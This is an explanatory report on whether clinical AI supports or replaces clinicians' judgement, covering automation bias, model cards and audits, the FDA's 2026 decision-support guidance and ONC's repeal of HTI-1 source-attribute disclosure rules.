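# Auditing and transparency for clinical AI as safeguards against replacing human judgement

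## What clinical algorithms do, and when support becomes replacement

Clinical algorithms are computer programs that hospitals, clinics and health insurers use when making decisions about individual patients. Some consist of a few rules, such as one that checks each new prescription against the patient's allergies. Others are statistical models that estimate how likely a patient is to develop a dangerous condition, or image-recognition software that looks for disease in a photograph of the eye. Many are forms of clinical decision support, which is software that gives a clinician information, a score or a recommendation about a particular patient. The name implies that the software supports the clinician, who makes the decision.

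Doctors, regulators, insurers and researchers disagree about whether that division holds in practice. Here, support means that the clinician forms a judgement that could depart from the system's output, and does depart from it when there is good reason. Replacement means that the output settles the decision, whether no human takes part or a human signs without judging. The difference lies in how people use a program, so the same program can do both on one ward. It supports a doctor who sees a high risk score, examines the patient and concludes that the score is wrong. It replaces the judgement of a colleague who orders antibiotics because the score crossed a threshold, even though her name is on the order.

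### The main kinds of system

The oldest and simplest clinical algorithms are rule-based alerts, which appear when a predefined condition is met. In everyday prescribing software, a doctor enters a drug, and the program compares it with the patient's record and shows a warning if the two conflict. The doctor can then drop the drug or override the warning. Clinicians override many of these warnings. AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019), a digest from the US government's patient-safety agency, summarises a hospital study in which clinicians overrode nearly 340,000 alerts over three years.

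The Epic Sepsis Model, a predictive tool from the health-records company Epic Systems, calculates a risk score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes for patients in the emergency department and on the wards. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. By Epic's count, 731 hospitals were using the second version of the model in August 2025. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. With the alarm set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the visits it flagged involved sepsis, depending on the health system. A hospital that treated every flagged patient for sepsis would therefore be wrong most of the time, so the tool makes sense only if somebody judges each alarm.

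Image-reading software looks for disease in scans and photographs, but how much of the interpretation it leaves to the clinician varies. In breast screening, the device and the clinician both search for possible cancers, as Macquarie University's *How machine learning supports clinician decision making* describes, so the clinician can compare her own reading with the software's. With retina software, a general practitioner can refer a patient to a specialist on a positive result without interpreting the photograph, according to Macquarie University's *How machine learning is embedded to support clinician decision making*. The GP still decides whether to refer the patient, but has no independent view of the image.

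Language models, the newest kind, can draft a diagnosis or a treatment plan in the form of an ordinary clinical note. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* reports that the first to win European approval as a medical device, in 2025, was Prof Valmed, a decision-support tool that answers from what it finds in a curated database of guidelines and published literature. A language model's draft may read equally well whether it is right or wrong. *Black Box Warning*, an early discussion of language models in infectious-disease medicine, predicted that doctors would overlook fabricated statements because people tend to defer to automated aids.

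Insurers also use algorithms, and the person who sees the output is usually a reviewer who has never met the patient. Many US health plans require prior authorisation, which means the plan must approve a treatment before it will pay. A coverage algorithm compares the doctor's request with the plan's criteria for medical necessity and helps to decide whether to approve it, refuse it or examine it more closely. In June 2025 roughly 60 insurers pledged, among other things, that a licensed and qualified clinician would review every refusal on grounds of medical necessity. The American Medical Association (AMA, 2026), the main professional body of US doctors, surveyed 1,000 practising physicians about prior authorisation, and only 24% said that appropriately qualified clinicians consistently carried out such reviews. Doctors are one side in this dispute, and they see a refusal without seeing how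 the insurer reached it. But their answers show that a promise of human review does little to reassure people who cannot observe the review.

### From showing information to acting alone

People often rank clinical software by how much it does before a human intervenes. The AMA maintains one such scale because it also maintains the CPT codes that US doctors use to bill for their services, and 43 of those codes now describe AI-enabled services. The AMA's coding panel revised the scale's categories in May 2026. The table lists the steps beside the nearest category in the AMA's *CPT Appendix S*.

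| Step | What the software does | What the clinician does | Nearest AMA category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying information | Shows or marks relevant data | Interprets the data and writes the report | Assistive |
| Scoring or ranking | Puts patients or options on a scale | Decides what the score means for this patient | Augmentative |
| Recommending | Gives one diagnosis or treatment | Accepts or rejects it | Autonomous, Level I |
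| Acting unless stopped | Announces an action, then carries it out | Objects in time, or lets it pass | Autonomous, Level II |
| Acting alone | Starts and continues treatment | Reviews results over many actions and can intervene | Autonomous, Level III |

Under one classification, software that recommends a diagnosis for a doctor to approve already counts as autonomous, because the category depends on how the program gets from its input to its output and not on who makes the final decision. Other scales draw the lines elsewhere, including a five-degree one that Bitterman and colleagues borrowed from self-driving cars. *When Doctors and AI Interact* discusses this scale and cautions against reading it as a rule for blame, in which responsibility shifts from the doctor to the designer with each degree, since even a highly automated system depends on the many people who shaped its instructions.

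Replacement can happen at every step of a scale like this, so the scale cannot locate it. A radiologist who examines only the areas that the software marked has left the search of the rest of the image to the software. If a ward team visits patients in order of risk score and runs out of time, the score has determined who gets no visit. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* describes a tool that labels a skin lesion benign or malignant, with the doctor expected to look at the original image too. A doctor who reads only the label has not made a diagnosis. Further up the scale, a chance to object is useless if the warning goes to an inbox that nobody checks.

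A program that acts by itself can also leave part of a clinician's judgement in place. Suppose a program adjusts a patient's insulin automatically, and a specialist reviews a month of doses and changes the target. The program has replaced her judgement about each dose, but she still judges the treatment as a whole.

The law tends to classify a product by the purpose its maker declares. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that European device rules use intended purpose to separate software that informs a decision from software that drives one, even though a system's real influence depends on how clinicians use it. A maker can declare in good faith that its product only informs, but busy clinicians can still do whatever it suggests.

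### How judgement drops out

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output over other evidence. It can lead to errors of commission, in which a clinician acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a clinician misses a problem because the system did not flag it. With prescribing alerts, for example, a doctor may withhold a safe drug because of a false warning or prescribe a dangerous one because no warning appeared. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), 120 medical students tested on a simulated system made errors of both kinds. Laziness does not fully explain such errors, since earlier laboratory work cited in the paper found people who followed wrong advice after looking at all the information they needed to refute it.

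Nominal review is human sign-off that has no real chance of changing the outcome. Automation bias can cause it, but a reviewer may also have only a minute per case, or lack the training to disagree or the authority to reverse anything. Nominal review is a condition of the work rather than a tendency in a person, as automation bias is, so a hospital could train its staff thoroughly against the bias and still leave them no time to review properly.

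The usual stated goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes a measure for each part. Relative AI reliance concerns cases in which the person was wrong at first and switched to the system's correct answer. Relative self-reliance concerns cases in which the system was wrong and the person kept their own correct answer.

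An invented example shows why both measures are needed. A doctor writes down a diagnosis for each of 100 patients and then sees the system's answer. In 10 cases she was wrong and the system was right, in 5 she was right and the system was wrong, and in the rest they agreed. If she now adopts the system's answer every time, she corrects all 10 of her errors and spoils 5 good diagnoses. Her relative AI reliance is 10 out of 10 and her relative self-reliance is 0 out of 5. Her accuracy has risen by five percentage points, which may be a success, but the system has replaced her judgement. Detecting this requires a record of what she thought before she saw the output, and in ordinary practice nobody keeps one.

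### Four things called transparency

People who agree that clinical AI should be transparent may be asking for quite different things.

One is transparency about the system, which covers what it is for, what data its developer trained it on, how well it performed and in which patients. A model card is a short standard document that states a model's purpose, training data, performance and limits. Source attributes are similar but more detailed. They are 31 items of information about how a decision support tool was built, tested and maintained, which US certification rules required developers to make available. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* argues that their main readers were always hospital purchasing officers and quality committees, not doctors at the bedside.

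Transparency about a single output has a narrower purpose, which is to show why a particular patient got a particular score or recommendation. The explanation might list the blood results that raised the score, or cite the guideline passage from which a language model took its advice. A doctor can check this against what she knows of the patient, so it is much more useful to her than the model's average performance at another hospital.

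Transparency also extends to the patient, who may want to know that software contributed to the diagnosis, and how much. *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* proposes that what a doctor must disclose should depend on the software's autonomy in the decision and its effect on the relationship between doctor and patient.

Finally, logs of use record what the system displayed, to whom and when, and what the clinician did next. Of the four, only logs cover what clinicians do. Without them, a hospital could publish a flawless model card, explain every score and inform every patient, and still not know whether its doctors ever disagree with the software.

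### Three things to audit

An algorithmic audit is a structured examination of a system's errors, their causes and their consequences where the system is used. The term covers three tasks that are easily confused.

An audit of the model checks its outputs against the truth. Wong and colleagues did this when they compared patients' sepsis scores with whether they later developed sepsis, and checked whether accuracy differed by age, sex, race and ethnicity. An audit of the deployment examines how the deployer uses the model, including where it sets the alarm threshold, who receives the alarms, and how many arrive in a shift. The deployer is the hospital, clinic or insurer that puts the system into use, as distinct from its developer. The threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 in one of the four health systems and 37 in another, so a threshold copied from one system could have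 performed very poorly in another.

An audit of the human decision examines what clinicians did with the output and whether they were right to do it. The override rate, the share of a system's recommendations that clinicians reject or change, is the most convenient statistic but is a poor guide by itself. In the study of overridden drug alerts that AHRQ PSNet summarises, nearly all the overrides of duplicate-drug and allergy warnings were appropriate, while most overrides of warnings about kidney function or age were not. The researchers could tell this only because they judged whether the overrides were justified as well as counting them. A low rate is just as ambiguous, since clinicians may accept everything because the system is excellent or because they have stopped reading its recommendations. Auditors can investigate this by including cases with a known wrong recommendation, called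 seeded errors, in a test to see whether reviewers catch them.

### How widely doctors use these systems

The fullest recent US figures come from the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which 1,692 physicians answered in January and February. The AMA announced in its press release that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices, more than double the 38% of 2023. The 81% combines the 72% of respondents who named at least one use with the 9% who were unsure which AI uses their practice offered. The 2023 survey did not offer "unsure" as an answer, so the fair comparison is 38% in 2023, 48% in 2024 and 72% in 2026. Even that is approximate, because the list of uses grew from 15 to 17 and the AMA began to count partly completed questionnaires. Doximity, a professional network for clinicians, found 63% AI use among its own members in January 2026, according to TechTarget's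 *Survey*.

Most of this use only indirectly involves the decisions in dispute. The most common use in the AMA survey was summarising research and standards of care (39%), followed by drafting discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes (30%). Only 17% used AI to assist diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. But a summary also influences what a doctor thinks, and a drafted care plan is effectively a recommendation.

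The AMA survey also found that 88% of physicians had some concern about loss of skill, even if only mild. 70% were very or somewhat concerned about students and residents, compared with 28% about themselves. The survey measured opinions, so it cannot show whether anyone's skill has declined.

Supply has grown along with use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had authorised more than 1,450 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025, according to The Regulatory Review. Citing an expert report in the medical journal *JAMA*, Tobey, Carr and colleagues (2026) note in *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* that authorisation does not necessarily require proof that patients fare better.

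### The views in dispute

In August 2026 the AMA published a framework for keeping physicians central to patient care. But an opinion piece in *JAMA* the same week argued that AI is or soon will be better than doctors at much of their cognitive work, and that keeping a human in the loop may make outcomes worse. Owens (2026) discusses the two together in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*.

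Several positions lie between these extremes. Some people think clinicians must be able to see the basis for a recommendation in order to judge it. Others would leave disclosure to contracts between hospitals and vendors. A third group wants the law to reserve certain decisions, especially refusals of care, for licensed professionals. The European Union combines documentation, logs and human oversight. Another group relies on testing each system where it is used, and others would openly hand some clinical tasks to machines.

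Much of the disagreement is about facts: whether clinicians catch the system's errors, whether clinician and system together do better than the system alone, and whether an audit can tell if a clinician thought about a recommendation before agreeing with it. If clinicians seldom catch the errors, a rule requiring their signature protects patients very little.

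## The view that clinicians must be able to see the basis of a recommendation

A clinician may have no way to see a system's errors. If a program displays only "avoid contrast dye", a doctor can compare the instruction with her own opinion, but she cannot examine the reasoning behind it. Supporters of disclosure argue that she can then only obey the program or ignore it, and that neither is judgement. Two sets of US rules reflect this argument. One determines which software is exempt from regulation as a medical device, and the other required developers to describe how they built and tested their tools.

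### Why judgement needs reasons

A doctor can correct a colleague's advice by asking for the reason behind it, without either of them needing to know how often the colleague is right. For example, a doctor plans a scan that needs contrast dye, and a kidney specialist advises against it. She asks why, and he points to a blood test that showed poor kidney function. She tells him that the test was done last month, when the patient was badly dehydrated, and that yesterday's result was normal. He withdraws the advice.

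If the same advice comes from a program that gives no reason, the doctor still knows about the dehydration but doesn't know that it matters. She can judge the advice only by the program's overall reliability, which is the same for every patient. Suppose the program is right 95% of the time and she is right 90% of the time. Unless she can tell when the program is wrong, she would do best to follow it every time, and what she knows about the patient would never affect the decision. More time or better training would not help her. So if the argument is correct, a program that hides the basis of its recommendations replaces the doctor's judgement instead of supporting it, even when she is careful.

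Sceptics reply that doctors already rely on things they cannot inspect. Few could explain the chemistry of a potassium test, yet nobody thinks the laboratory has replaced their judgement. But a potassium result is a measurement, and the doctor still has to decide what it means for the patient, whereas a recommendation already includes much of that interpretation.

A doctor who distrusts a recommendation given without reasons can do more than "obey or ignore" it. She can examine the patient again or order another test, although she is then looking elsewhere for the reasons the program did not give. The argument also shows only that judgement needs visible reasons, and a doctor may not read them even when they are visible.

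### Four conditions for escaping device regulation

The FDA can require the maker of a medical device to obtain clearance or approval before selling it. In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which took some clinical software out of the legal definition of a device. The exemption is section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. As the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains, software qualifies only if it meets all four of these criteria:

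1. Its maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
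4. Its purpose is to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that the maker does not intend her to rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

The first criterion excludes image-reading software from the exemption, however much its maker discloses. It also excludes software that analyses a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor, because the stream counts as a pattern. Exempt software may still use a single blood glucose result from the laboratory, which counts as medical information. The third criterion limits the exemption to software for professionals, so a program that gives recommendations to patients or their carers remains a device.

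The argument about judgement is in the fourth criterion, through which Congress in effect let clinicians do some of the checking that the FDA would otherwise do before a product went on sale. Clinicians can do this only if they can see the basis of a recommendation. The word "primarily" allows a doctor to give the software's advice some weight, as long as the maker intends the decision to rest mainly on her own judgement.

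Insurers may not need this exemption. In the statute's text on govinfo, the US government's publications site, a separate clause excludes administrative software, including software for "determination of health benefit eligibility". An insurer could argue that its coverage algorithm falls under that clause, which does not require that anyone be able to review the basis of the output.

### What the FDA changed between 2022 and 2026

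The statute does not specify what a clinician must be able to see, or how much time she needs to review it. The FDA fills these gaps with guidance, which is not legally binding but explains to makers how the agency reads the law. It issued one version in September 2022. A transcript by Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy, survives as *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022), though the title gives the wrong year. The FDA issued a new version on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January to make a minor correction, deleting leftover references to time-critical decisions on two pages.

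| Issue | September 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One recommendation instead of a list | Fails criterion 3 | Still fails criterion 3, but the FDA will not enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Risk scores | Fail criterion 3 | The FDA applies the same leniency to some, such as a general score for future heart disease |
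| Time-critical decisions | Fail criteria 3 and 4 | Fail criterion 4 |
| Level of automation | The FDA considers it under criterion 3 | The FDA considers it under criterion 4 |
| Description of the method | A summary of the logic or methods | A summary of the general approach, which may include the logic |

In 2022 the FDA cited automation bias to justify its rule against single recommendations. It reasoned that users are more likely to accept a recommendation without considering other information when they see only one than when they see several. The law firm Covington argues that the rule was hard to follow because it seemed to require a list of options even when only one was clinically appropriate.

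On Covington's reading, the 2026 change is narrow. The FDA kept its interpretation of the statute but chose not to enforce the device rules for software that gives a single recommendation, so it could resume enforcement without a change in the law. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a note from another law firm, describes the change as allowing such software to fall outside the device definition, but Covington's reading is closer to the text. Covington also points out that the FDA does not explain how a developer should decide that only one option is clinically appropriate. This gap is awkward because deciding whether a particular patient has any reasonable alternative is a large part of the doctor's job. The FDA also dropped its earlier statement that single answers make automation bias more likely, and the new guidance contains no evidence against it.

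The FDA moved its rule on urgent decisions but hardly changed the rule's effect. In one of its examples, the agency will not enforce device rules against a program that predicts a patient's risk of a future cardiovascular event from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it is a device and the agency will focus its oversight on it. Both versions could use the same, equally visible inputs, but the doctor has less time to think about them in the urgent case, and a doctor with no time to consider the reasons can review the recommendation in name only.

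The same reasoning applies to alarms. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript that includes the FDA's full list of examples, counts software as a device if it analyses a patient's records to detect sepsis or stroke and then alerts a clinician. Sepsis alarms already in wide use resemble this description, but an example in non-binding guidance does not determine whether a particular product is a device.

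Cooley objects that doctors make urgent decisions all the time and that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 paper from an aeronautics conference. That is weak support, but Lyell and colleagues later found evidence of the bias in a prescribing experiment, at least among students using a simulator. The guidance still relies on the 2004 paper for its more specific claim that urgency makes the bias worse. Cooley and Covington both advise companies that would benefit from looser rules.

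### A tool that passes and a tool that fails

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling cover four matters:

- the purpose of the tool, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the medical information it needs as input, and how good that information has to be
- how the developer built and validated it, in plain language
- the facts about this patient that bear on the recommendation, including any data that are missing or look wrong

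A developer may take another approach if it lets the clinician review the basis independently.

One of the FDA's examples of software that passes lists treatment options for a patient with end-stage kidney disease. It takes the diagnosis, laboratory results and demographic details from the medical record and matches them to practice guidelines. The labelling identifies the intended users and patients, and the decision is not urgent. The doctor can see which inputs the software used and which guidelines it applied, and those guidelines describe the clinical studies behind them. The software also shows how the patient's details match the criteria for each treatment and whether any expected information was missing, so the doctor can notice if it has matched an outdated laboratory result to a criterion.

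The software that fails suggests follow-up options after a woman's annual mammogram. It reads the radiologist's report rather than the image, so it meets the first criterion. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and supplies a summary of its performance. The labelling identifies the users and patients, and the doctor has time to think. The FDA still treats it as a device for three reasons. The developer does not adequately disclose which information the software takes from the record and the report. It also gives too little detail about the development and validation data, such as the mix of sites, breast density and ethnicity, for a doctor to judge whether the results apply to her patients. Finally, the doctor cannot see which variables most influenced the recommendation.

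Neither tool's eligibility for the exemption depends on its accuracy. The mammogram tool could be the more accurate of the two, and its developer could still seek the FDA's permission to sell it as a device, or disclose more and try again for the exemption. The programs in another pair of examples are even more alike. One ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies, and it qualifies because it provides the full study reports and identifies the studies closest to the patient's case. A similar program for depression treatments does not qualify because it does neither of these things.

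Software that applies a guideline can meet this standard fairly easily, since the guideline consists of reasons that a doctor can follow. A model that has learned from 100,000 cases has no equivalent text for the doctor to read. Its developer can list the inputs, describe the data and indicate which variables mattered most, but experiments are needed to show whether such explanations help doctors catch errors. Language models raise a further difficulty, and Covington notes that the FDA does not address how a medical chatbot for clinicians could meet the criteria.

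In its 2026 guidance, the FDA also asks for somewhat less explanation of the method than it did in 2022. It then wanted plain-language background on inputs, logic, datasets and validation. It now asks for background about "underlying sources", with the most decision-relevant information first and further detail available on request. This may well help a busy doctor, who is unlikely to read a long technical description. But the developer chooses what she sees first, and may not know which detail would have made her doubt the recommendation.

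### The HTI-1 rule and its 31 source attributes

The second set of rules came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies electronic health record software. US hospitals and doctors need certified software to avoid cuts to their Medicare payments, so ONC's conditions reach most of the market. ONC's HTI-1 rule, which added requirements for predictive tools, took effect on 11 March 2024, and developers had to comply from 31 December 2024 (Gottlieb, Cannatti and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding ONC's Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*).

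The rule applied to predictive decision support interventions, which are tools that support decisions by using relationships learned from training data to produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. This includes a sepsis score derived from past patients' data, but not an allergy alert that follows a rule written by pharmacists, since the alert uses no training data. The definition did not depend on whether the FDA regarded the tool as a device.

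The rule required developers of certified software to provide 31 source attributes, in nine groups, for each predictive tool they supplied as part of that software. This requirement has since been targeted for repeal. CHAI (2024), a draft model card template, links its entries to the rule's paragraphs. It comes from the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies.

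| Group | Attributes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Who paid for the tool's development |
| Purpose | 4 | Whether the tool should inform, augment or replace clinical management |
| Cautioned uses | 2 | Patients or settings for which the tool is unsuitable |
| Development data and inputs | 4 | Whether the tool uses race, language or sex as an input |
| Fairness in development | 2 | Steps the developer took to reduce bias |
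| External validation | 4 | Who tested the tool on data from elsewhere |
| Measured performance | 5 | Accuracy on data from a source other than the training data |
| Ongoing maintenance | 4 | How often someone checks accuracy on local data |
| Updates | 2 | How often the developer corrects performance after finding a problem |

One attribute under "Purpose" required developers to state whether they designed the tool to inform, augment or replace clinical management, so a hospital could at least compare the stated role with how its staff used the tool. The rule allowed the answer "replace". Developers could also mark certain attributes as unavailable, including the results of external validation. A hospital could still learn from an empty entry that nobody had tested the tool outside the place where it was built.

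HTI-1 also required intervention risk management. Developers had to analyse a tool's risks in terms of validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy. They then had to take steps to reduce those risks and set policies for governing the tool, including policies on acquiring and using data. They also had to make a summary of these practices public.

Certified software had to make the source attributes themselves available to a smaller audience, "a limited set of identified users", so a hospital could give access to a few specialists in its informatics department and to no one on the wards. The FDA's fourth criterion requires the information to reach the professional who uses the recommendation, whereas a developer could satisfy HTI-1 even if that professional never saw any of it.

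### A filled-in model card

CHAI's November 2024 draft includes a completed card for BriefCase-Triage, an Aidoc tool that looks for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. The tool is a device because it analyses images, and the FDA has cleared it. CHAI offers the card as an illustration and does not endorse the product. An Aidoc representative served on the working group that produced the template. The main entries read as follows.

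| Entry | Aidoc's answer, in brief |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Flag suspected bleeding on non-contrast head scans of adults, to help specialists prioritise their reading |
| Cautioned uses | Anything other than triage |
| Known risks | False alarms and missed bleeds may cost radiologists time |
| Known biases | None |
| Clinical risk level | Low |
| Model and output | A neural network that gives a yes-or-no answer |
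| Development data | More than 10,000 scans from varied sites; the names of partner institutions are confidential |
| Accuracy | Sensitivity 96.15% and specificity 94.83%, in 220 cases from five US sites |
| Fairness | No significant difference by age, gender or location; data on race unavailable |
| Speed | Average notification time of 33.5 seconds, against 267.6 for an earlier device |

Sensitivity is the share of scans with a bleed that the tool flags, and specificity is the share of scans without a bleed that it leaves unflagged. In the test, the tool flagged 100 of the 104 scans with a bleed (96%) and left 110 of the 116 without one unflagged (95%), so 94% of its alarms were correct. But nearly half the scans in the test showed bleeding. At a hospital where only 5% of head scans show a bleed, the tool would correctly flag about 48 of the 50 scans with bleeding in every 1,000 and wrongly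 flag about 49 of the other 950, so only about half its alarms would be correct. A statistician could work this out from the card, but a radiologist who glanced at "96%" could easily expect far fewer false alarms than she would get.

Aidoc also reports no known biases, but it had no data on the race of the patients in its test, so it could not have found a racial difference in that group. It describes the consequence of a missed bleed as lost time for the radiologist. A hospital would also want to know how a miss affects the patient, whose scan may wait while flagged scans move ahead.

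The tool does not show the radiologist why it flagged a scan. She gets a small, unmarked preview image, labelled as not for diagnostic use, and must then read the full scan herself. She can still form a judgement, because she has the scan and the training to interpret it. Her case is an important exception to the claim that a clinician who is given no reasons can only obey or ignore a recommendation. The claim is strongest when the clinician cannot check the original evidence, as when a general practitioner receives a result from retina software and cannot interpret the photograph.

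### Intended use and actual use

Critics object that a law about intended use cannot establish actual use. Under the fourth criterion, the FDA considers whether the maker intends the clinician to rely primarily on the software, not whether she does. In the kidney example, the FDA assumes that the doctor will have enough time and training to understand the guidelines. A doctor with thirty patients may have neither, and the software remains exempt even if she accepts the first treatment on the list without opening the explanation. The FDA says developers may "in some cases" need usability testing to find out whether their product meets the criterion, but it does not ask hospitals to check what happens after they install it.

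Congress did allow the health secretary to bring exempt software back under device regulation after finding that its use would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The secretary must first consider whether professionals have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of a recommendation, and in what environment they use the software. These questions are much closer to actual use. But the secretary must identify evidence for the finding, which somebody would first have to collect from the places where clinicians use the software, and must also publish a proposed order and allow at least 30 days for comment.

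Defenders of disclosure reply that it also serves readers other than the bedside clinician. The Regulatory Review made this argument about the source attributes, and CHAI intends its model card for procurement and internal governance of AI tools. A hospital committee has time to read a card, and may include a statistician who will notice that nearly half the test scans showed a bleed. The committee can ask Aidoc for results by race, test the tool on the hospital's own scans, or refuse to buy it. Wong and colleagues' results show that hospitals need to choose a local threshold for sepsis alarms, which is also a task for such a committee rather than for a doctor in the middle of a shift.

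This is a good reason to require disclosure, but it changes the original claim. The committee judges whether a tool is good enough for its patients in general, while the doctor has to judge whether a recommendation is right for the patient in front of her. A document that only the committee reads cannot help her do that. If the brain-bleed tool performs well, a committee may reasonably approve it, and radiologists may then start to hurry through the scans it has not flagged. The committee would need records of how they read those scans to find that out.

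## The view that contracts and the market can replace disclosure rules

If hospital committees are the main readers of source attributes, they could ask for the information before they buy a tool. A developer that refused might lose the sale, and one whose customers never asked could spend the money on something those customers wanted more. On this view, a legal duty to disclose is expensive and tells buyers little that they could not find out themselves. ONC came to accept much of this view, and in October 2026 it repealed the disclosure rules it had issued less than three years earlier.

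### ONC's reasons for repeal

On 29 December 2025, ONC, then calling itself ASTP/ONC, published a proposed rule known as HTI-5, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The agency argued that the existing requirements cost developers too much and slowed innovation. For example, certified software had to support predictive tools that used any item in a national list of standard health data, including patients' phone numbers, which few models need. ONC proposed a shorter list that kept items such as medications, allergies, clinical notes and treatment plans.

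ONC also doubted that anyone read the source attributes. Developers had told it that most clinicians lack the time or the technical background to use them while treating patients. The attributes had been available since the start of 2025, yet ONC knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed one. It also had seen no public evidence that disclosure had led a hospital to remove a poor algorithm or to test an algorithm on its own patients.

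When ONC issued HTI-1, it predicted that better-informed hospitals would choose more accurate tools. It estimated savings of up to $3 billion over ten years for sepsis alone. It later concluded that hospitals were not getting these benefits.

HTI-1 also raised a question of fairness between companies, because it applied only to developers of certified health records software. Their trade body, the EHR Association, complained to ONC in April 2025 that many other technology companies offered similar AI without the same duties, and called this "simply unacceptable". ONC accepted that it lacked the legal power to treat all these companies alike.

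ONC also had a reason unrelated to whether disclosure worked. A January 2025 presidential order required agencies to review what they had done under the previous administration's AI order, which the president had revoked. ONC had proposed the source attributes more than six months before the revoked order was issued, but it acknowledged that the attributes and the order had much the same aims.

ONC also argued that cheaper certification would increase competition, because more companies would seek it and hospitals would have more products to choose from. It repeated this argument in the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). The change could help a new company that wants to sell a complete health records system. It does less for a start-up that sells only a sepsis model, because such companies were often outside HTI-1 already, as the EHR Association had complained.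 For AI tools, the repeal mostly relieves the established records vendors.

ONC expected the market to sustain many of the functions it stopped certifying. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) explains that developers are expected to keep supplying a well-established function without a certification requirement. Family health history is a good example, since doctors would notice at once if that section of the record disappeared. But source attributes were a year old at the time of the proposal, and by ONC's own account hardly anyone used them, so ONC could drop them only on the ground that buyers would not miss them. Buyers who want source attributes will have to get them by contract.

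### How good the evidence of disuse is

ONC mainly found no public evidence that anyone used the attributes, which is weak support for the claim that nobody did. A hospital committee that reads a disclosure and rejects a tool has no reason to publish that decision. The statement about clinicians comes from developers, who bear the cost of the rule. ONC's source for it is a letter the EHR Association wrote less than four months after the compliance deadline.

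The developers are still probably right about clinicians, especially since HTI-1 let hospitals limit access to a few specialists. This counts against the idea that source attributes help at the bedside, but they could help a committee, which may need to open a document only once to decide against a purchase.

Elsewhere in the same proposal, ONC had much better evidence of use for the features of certified software that help clinicians reconcile records, for instance by comparing a patient's medication list from another hospital with their own. Epic reported that its customers had reconciled 66 million medications, and Oracle Health reported that clinicians rejected 2.69 million outside medication entries a month. These figures came from developers' reports on how certified software performs in real use. The reports covered 2024, before source attributes reached users, so they could not have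 included comparable figures for source attributes. HTI-5 now limits such reporting to the connections through which programs exchange data, and developers will not have to produce those figures later.

ONC also judged the savings early, less than one year into a ten-year forecast, and many hospitals would not have chosen a new sepsis tool in that time. Still, ONC was entitled to ask for an example, and one documented case of a hospital dropping a bad model after reading a source attribute would have been a good answer.

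### What the final rule removes and keeps

ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026 and published it in the Federal Register two days later. The decision support changes take effect on 28 December 2026. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, they remove:

- the requirement that certified software support source attributes
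- the requirement that users be able to see and modify them
- intervention risk management for predictive tools
- a related continuing duty on developers as a condition of certification

The repeal covers evidence-based tools, which apply published guidelines or similar rules, as well as predictive ones, so it also removes requirements that predate 2024. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists four items that developers already had to supply for decision support before HTI-1: the published source of the advice, the developer, the funder, and the dates of release and revision. HTI-1 absorbed these requirements, and the criterion that had contained them expired at the start of 2025. ONC declined to bring it back, so certification will no longer guarantee that a hospital can find out who paid for a tool.

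Certified software must still be able to run both evidence-based and predictive tools, and to use medications and allergies as data for the evidence-based ones. ONC also kept the requirement that users be able to give feedback on evidence-based tools, with a record that includes the action they took. This limited log of use does not cover predictive tools such as sepsis scores.

*HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) described ONC's final rule as significantly scaled back from its proposal. Almost all of the scaling back was in areas other than AI disclosure.

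| Matter | Proposal, December 2025 | Final rule, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Certification criteria removed, of 60 | 34 | 14 |
| Criteria revised | 7 | 7 |
| Criteria left unchanged | 19 | 39 |
| Privacy and security criteria | Remove | Keep |
| Rules against blocking access to health data | Change several definitions and exceptions | No change for now |
| Source attributes | Remove all | Removes all |
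| Intervention risk management | Remove | Removes |
| Projected savings | $1.53 billion | More than $1.5 billion |

The savings hardly changed, although ONC removed fewer than half as many criteria as it had proposed. Healthcare Innovation's *HHS Proposes HTI-5 Rule to Streamline Certification Program* (2025) gives the figure for the proposal. Both totals cover the whole rule, so neither shows how much of the savings comes from ending AI disclosure. That figure is needed to compare the cost of disclosure with its benefits.

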